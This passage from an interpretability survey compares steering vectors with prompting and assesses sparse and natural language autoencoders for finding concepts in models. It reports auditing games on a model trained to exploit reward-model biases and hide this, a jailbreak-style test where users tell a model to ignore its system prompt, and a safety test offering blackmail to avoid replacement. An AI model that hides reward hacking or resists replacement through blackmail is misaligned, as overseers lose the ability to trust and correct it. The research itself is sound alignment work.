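An October 2025 comparison used tasks that don't need a judge model. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered the chat version of Gemma-2-9B toward particular formats, and the base version toward step-by-step reasoning on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and SVAMP:

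| Task | Mean difference | Best SAE feature | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 97.6% | 43.9% | 67.1% (adding the word "JSON") |
| Lower case | 95.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% (instruction) |
| Upper case | 65.5% | 81.6% | 70.1% (instruction) |
| GSM8K | 58.7% | 52.2% | 69.7% (eight worked examples) |
| SVAMP | 56.0% | 70.8% | 80.6% (eight worked examples) |

Neither form of steering was consistently better. In the maths tests, steering along an SAE feature at constant strength could make the model repeat one word, so Xie reduced the strength as the answer progressed. Xie used different rates of reduction for GSM8K and SVAMP, choosing the best of those tried for each, which may favour the SAE somewhat.

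Much of the effect on maths came from how the answer began. Steering with the mean difference made the model start with "First", and just adding that word to the prompt gave 58.2% on GSM8K. The best feature for steering toward upper case was described as being about rules in user agreements, which often contain passages in capitals. The description was probably not wrong, but it left out the capitals, which were what mattered for steering.

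### Newer models and better training

AxBench included a vector trained only to make answers with the concept more probable. It had the lowest steering score of all, 0.026, largely because of how it was trained. When Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) varied the vector's strength at random during training, the score at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.072 to 0.663 (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*).

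They improved it further by training on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Adding the vector has to favour the answer with the concept, and projecting out its direction has to favour the other. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, also learned the strength during training and applied the vector to only four tokens of the prompt, the first two and the last two. These are the AxBench scores for both approaches:

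| Model | Prompting | Vector on all tokens | Vector on four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.060 | 0.947 | 1.102 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | not tested |

A well-trained vector can thus match or beat prompting on some models, but these scores don't show how badly steering can harm accuracy. The relevance rating measures only whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is correct. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B solved 97.0% of a small set of maths problems. It solved 93.4% when prompted to include a concept, 79.2% with a vector applied to four tokens, and 6.9% with one applied to all tokens. Bao and colleagues had given the all-token vector an AxBench score of 0.982. On the maths problems, prompting also conveyed the concept better than the four-token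 vector, with a steering score of 1.47 against 1.08.

Training also affects the scores of the reference methods. On Gemma-2-2B, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.867 for a learned shift of the activations and 0.914 for LoRA. AxBench's LoRA scored about 0.64 on the same model.

AxBench did not test neurons, and its closest method to a subspace method was LoReFT, which rewrites the contents of a small subspace. LoReFT beat ReFT-r1 in the original benchmark, 0.741 to 0.543, but it also edited several layers instead of one. On Gemma-3-27B, LoReFT scored 0.436 and the single vector scored 1.269, though a more thorough search for training settings might have raised LoReFT's score. These results don't settle whether steering benefits from more dimensions.

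Steering worked clearly better than prompting when users tried to override the instructions. In one test, Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to stop Gemma-3-27B from showing certain behaviours while the user told it to ignore its system prompt. The steering vector scored 0.734 out of 2, and the better of two prompts scored 0.275. Without such attacks, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering did.

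### What a steering result shows about representation

Prompting's lead matters to anyone who wants to control a model, but it isn't evidence against directions or SAE features as descriptions of what a model represents. A prompt works through the whole network, which developers have trained to follow instructions, so its success doesn't show where the network stores the concept or in what form. A vector can provide evidence about both even if it steers less well.

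The strength of that evidence depends on how researchers found the vector. Training a vector to change the output, like distributed alignment search, can find a change to the activations that the model would never produce itself. Bao and colleagues found that the best direction for the same concept differed between vectors trained for all tokens and vectors trained for four prompt tokens. A high score for a trained vector is therefore weak evidence that its direction is the one the model normally uses.

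Mean differences and SAE features are not fitted to the model's output, so their effect on the output is a more independent test. Selecting features by their output scores makes the test less independent. When Jørgensen and Hansen skipped this selection, their features steered only slightly worse. This result is better evidence that the tags describe what the features do, because the researchers had matched tags to features without looking at the model's output.

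Steering can succeed for a shallow reason. Late in a network, a vector may do little more than make one word likely, and the judge may give the answer a higher score because it contains that word. Effects on the content of an answer are more informative. With a feature for ornithology turned up, the model described Walt Disney's life as if he were a bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave this answer 0 for the concept.

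Failure to steer is weak evidence that a model lacks a representation. The strength, layer or description may be wrong, and moving activations in a straight line may not suit a concept that lies along a curve. Steering with the layer-8 feature for "primary" did not make the model write about that concept, but it did make the model continue as if it had just read "primary", as one would expect from a feature that represents the word in the input.

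## Finding concepts that nobody named in advance

Detection and steering both start from a chosen concept, but auditors and scientists often have only an outcome to explain. For example, a model sometimes answers English questions in Russian, or some headlines get far more clicks than others, and nobody knows which concept explains the outcome.

A probe can't identify unnamed concepts by itself. Someone could train a probe to predict how many clicks a headline gets, but this would produce a single direction without a name. If surprise raises clicks and length lowers them, the direction mixes the two, and nothing in the probe's weights separates them. The difference between the mean activations for popular and unpopular headlines has the same problem. To train a probe for surprise, a researcher must already suspect that surprise matters and label examples of it. Reading the texts that score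 highest along the mixed direction may suggest a name, but this works best when one concept dominates.

### The discovery argument

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially useful for finding unknown concepts, even if other methods handle known ones better. They call a concept unknown when the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, though the concept itself may be familiar, such as surprise.

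In published results, autoencoders did poorly on tasks where the concept is given in advance, such as detecting basketball players or steering toward a chosen topic, but did well on tasks where the goal is to find the concept, such as learning what predicts clicks.

The next premise is that the failures occur because an autoencoder loses part of the activation that a probe can use, and because developers have trained models to follow prompts. But probes and prompts are useful only after someone names the concept.

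The third premise is that a dictionary makes an endless search manageable by offering a finite list of candidates that are specific enough to be informative. For example, a feature for rabbits can show that a model is planning to write "rabbit", which a feature for all animals would be too general to show.

Finally, Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable features can still help researchers discover concepts. Once researchers have found a concept through a feature, they can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature. If the feature fired on only half the relevant headlines, the new labels will also cover the ones it missed.

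This last premise holds for false leads, but it doesn't help with concepts that the dictionary lacks, because nobody labels data for a concept that never appeared on the list. The synthetic tests described earlier showed that a dictionary can miss most of the true features. A concept may also be spread over many features, which researchers have to group, for instance with Ising couplings, before they can name it. The argument therefore supports using a dictionary to generate ideas, but a search that finds no new concepts is weak evidence that the network has none.

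It is also unclear whether autoencoders are the best source of hypotheses. A reply to Marks in the discussion of Google DeepMind's negative results compares them to clustering and other unsupervised methods, and notes that techniques that don't need access to a model's activations might generate hypotheses just as well.

### Headlines and rhymes

In the clearest application to text analysis, described by Peng and colleagues, Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. They selected the features that best predicted an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. A language model then named each feature, producing hypotheses such as "headlines that mention protests get more clicks". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, simple prompting or the same procedure without an autoencoder, and human raters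 found its hypotheses more helpful.

When researchers select features from a long list, they need to test them again on new data because some will pass the first test by chance. If a dictionary has 10,000 features and none is related to clicks, about 100 will still pass a test with a 1% false-positive rate. If researchers then label new headlines for those 100 concepts and repeat the test, only about one will pass again.

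Researchers can also use features to form hypotheses about a model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. This suggested that the model chooses a rhyme in advance and writes toward it, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on the features. Anthropic later found the same kind of planning in Claude Opus 4.6 with a method that uses no dictionary, described below.

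### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover an objective that the researchers had trained into a model. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that found 52 biases shared by all reward models (the models that score a language model's answers during training). Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents said reward models scored such recipes higher. The objective behind these habits was to give answers that reward models would wrongly score highly.

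Three of four research teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoder features, analysis of the training data and attempts to provoke the behaviour. The fourth had neither the model's weights nor its training data. Features helped because people interpret them by reading the passages that activate them. When those passages come from the model's training data, a feature related to reward-model bias leads directly to the documents that reveal the behaviour.

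Semantic search can find the same documents without using the audited model's activations. It ranks passages by how similar their meaning is to a query, so an auditor can search for "reward model bias". Marks says it was a good baseline in the game. He mainly concludes that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than the team had realised, and that tasks where interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than he had thought. The features helped find the secret, but the game is weak evidence that they were necessary.

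A later experiment supports this reading. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both important. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the model's own data and failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. An autoencoder may therefore miss a secret that doesn't appear often enough in its training data.

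### From an activation to text and back

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) introduced earlier replace the dictionary with ordinary English. They use two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of a word's embedding and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor uses only this description to produce a vector $\hat h$ that should match $h$.

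Unmodified copies of the model do this badly, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be considering at the point where each one ended. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this training, the reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variance in the original activations.

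The main stage of training needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns the reward

$$r = -\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

Suppose $h$ is (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor turns two descriptions into (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Their rewards are −0.08 and −0.40, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. It also adjusts the reconstructor so that its outputs for both descriptions move closer to (0.6, 0.8). A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to the original summaries. Without a constraint like this, the two copies could develop a private code.

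Researchers can also test an NLA's description by editing it. The description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the line about the carrot mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled.

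Steering with a vector built from the word "mouse" might just make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the difference between the two versions made odd answers much more common, and a random vector had less effect. The description evidently captured something that influences the choice of number, though the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

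### Fluent descriptions that the activation does not support

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it while describing it wrongly. If the verbalizer wrote "Norway" for every activation about Sweden and used another word for Norway, the reconstructor could learn the substitution and recover the activations perfectly.

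Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words. This is good evidence against a code hidden in punctuation or word order, but a consistent swap of Norway for Sweden would remain after translation.

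The invented details mentioned earlier are common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The text the model had read contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. One text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A separate NLA that Lek and colleagues trained themselves named him as both "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" in its description of the activation.

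Yet the descriptions were informative. A judge model that saw only a description from one of the released NLAs could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues' figure for unsupported claims is also an imperfect measure of how often descriptions misrepresent activations, because a claim about a word the model is about to write may be true of the activation even though nothing in the preceding text supports it.

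Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved in their own training runs on three models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. They also found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for themes that repeat across descriptions and check specific claims separately.

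Part of the problem is that some useful information doesn't affect the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that rules out the last two is informative, but the remaining two still average to zero. The reconstructor must output a single vector of length one, and its expected squared error is 2 with or without the description. Lek and colleagues instead trained a reconstructor to recover the activation from a noisy copy, a task where ruling out candidates helps. This kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

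Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for verifiably true claims and a penalty for false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate when applied briefly at the end of training, but vague when applied throughout. Results on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps. With further training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or the technique behind a mathematical answer.

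A true statement in a description of an activation can also come from the model that wrote the description rather than the model being studied. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods for turning activations into text, using questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better method answered 64% correctly, and so did a model given the original text and no activations. When the verbalizing model had stored facts that the studied model lacked, its answers tended to come from its own stored facts. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the studied model, which reduces this mismatch, but its output can still include inferences that the activation doesn't contain.

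### The auditing game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden objective, this time training both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the NLA found the objective in 12–15% of attempts without access to the model's training data. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that linked the addition to known biases of reward models.

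This goes beyond retrieving documents, because neither the agent nor the NLA's training text included the invented study. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already been trained on those documents and might have supplied the connection itself instead of reading it from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since either route reveals what the model learned, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe.

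The advantage also depended on the setup. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, search worked well and the NLA added nothing. Even with the NLA, at least 85% of attempts without training data failed, so an audit that finds no hidden objective is weak evidence that there isn't one.

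### Natural behaviour is harder

Training a secret into a model can leave unusually clear traces. To test tools on behaviour that nobody implanted, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched for odd responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, given a function defined as `randomNum(max, min)`, Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 responses that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code actually returns 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names were misleading it.

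An AI agent then tried to predict whether such edits would change the model's behaviour. Across 1,294 proposed edits, an agent that read only the conversation had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.812 with sparse autoencoder features and 0.808 with NLA descriptions. Neither tool helped, even when the number of queries or the agent's instructions varied.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but they explicitly identified the detail as the cause for only 3 of the 479 effective edits examined. Some descriptions were misleading. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a part of the prompt that gave "xqc" as a default setting for another tool. But the descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and the agent wrongly concluded that editing that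 part of the prompt would make no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the published NLA discoveries depended on NLAs. They described the behaviour in four of Anthropic's case studies, including the rhyme, to Claude Opus without giving the cause, and Opus could guess the explanation each time. A good guess still needs evidence, which an NLA may supply, but a discovery is more impressive if people couldn't have guessed it from the behaviour alone.

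### From a discovery to a confirmed concept

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, shows how researchers can check a discovered concept. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning any suspicion, but an NLA description of its activations, which is a hypothesis about what the model represents, included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

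The first step is to collect fresh examples with known labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts from 16 evaluations and from ordinary use, and generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions did. Occasional errors add up under this rule. If one description in 1,000 wrongly suggested awareness, about 5% of transcripts would count. They found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 evaluations, including 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, the rate was under 1%.

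These labels record whether a transcript came from a test, not whether the model believed it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld argue that the activations might instead encode that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. The labelled set should therefore also include realistic tests and genuine requests that look like exam questions, just as a labelled set for truth should include unfamiliar true statements and familiar false ones.

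The second step is to train a probe on some of those examples and test it on new kinds of evaluation. If a simple linear probe can separate evaluations from genuine requests that look just as artificial, the information is in the activations, not just in the verbalizer's output. The probe would also need far less compute than an NLA, which generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention probes as a possible alternative but don't report this experiment.

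The third step is to intervene. The researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, and measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in every case, though several differences were within the noise. They also computed a direction from the mean difference in activations between prompts that did and didn't state that the model was being tested. Steering with this direction raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering against it lowered measured awareness. In three other evaluations, steering against it also made the model mention being tested less often, so the direction affects the model's writing as well as the NLA's output. To find out whether awareness explains the model's good behaviour, researchers would have to check whether the model blackmails the engineer more often when they suppress that direction.

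The last step is to compare the NLA with a strong model that reads only the transcript, by having both predict something measurable, such as whether a more realistic prompt will change the model's decision about blackmail. The result depends on which model reads the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate at identifying a writer's age group or native language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This suggests that the descriptions contained knowledge the model couldn't readily report. But Claude Opus 4.8, using only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source. If such a model predicts the blackmail decision as well as the NLA does, the concept may still be real, but finding it didn't require access to the activations.
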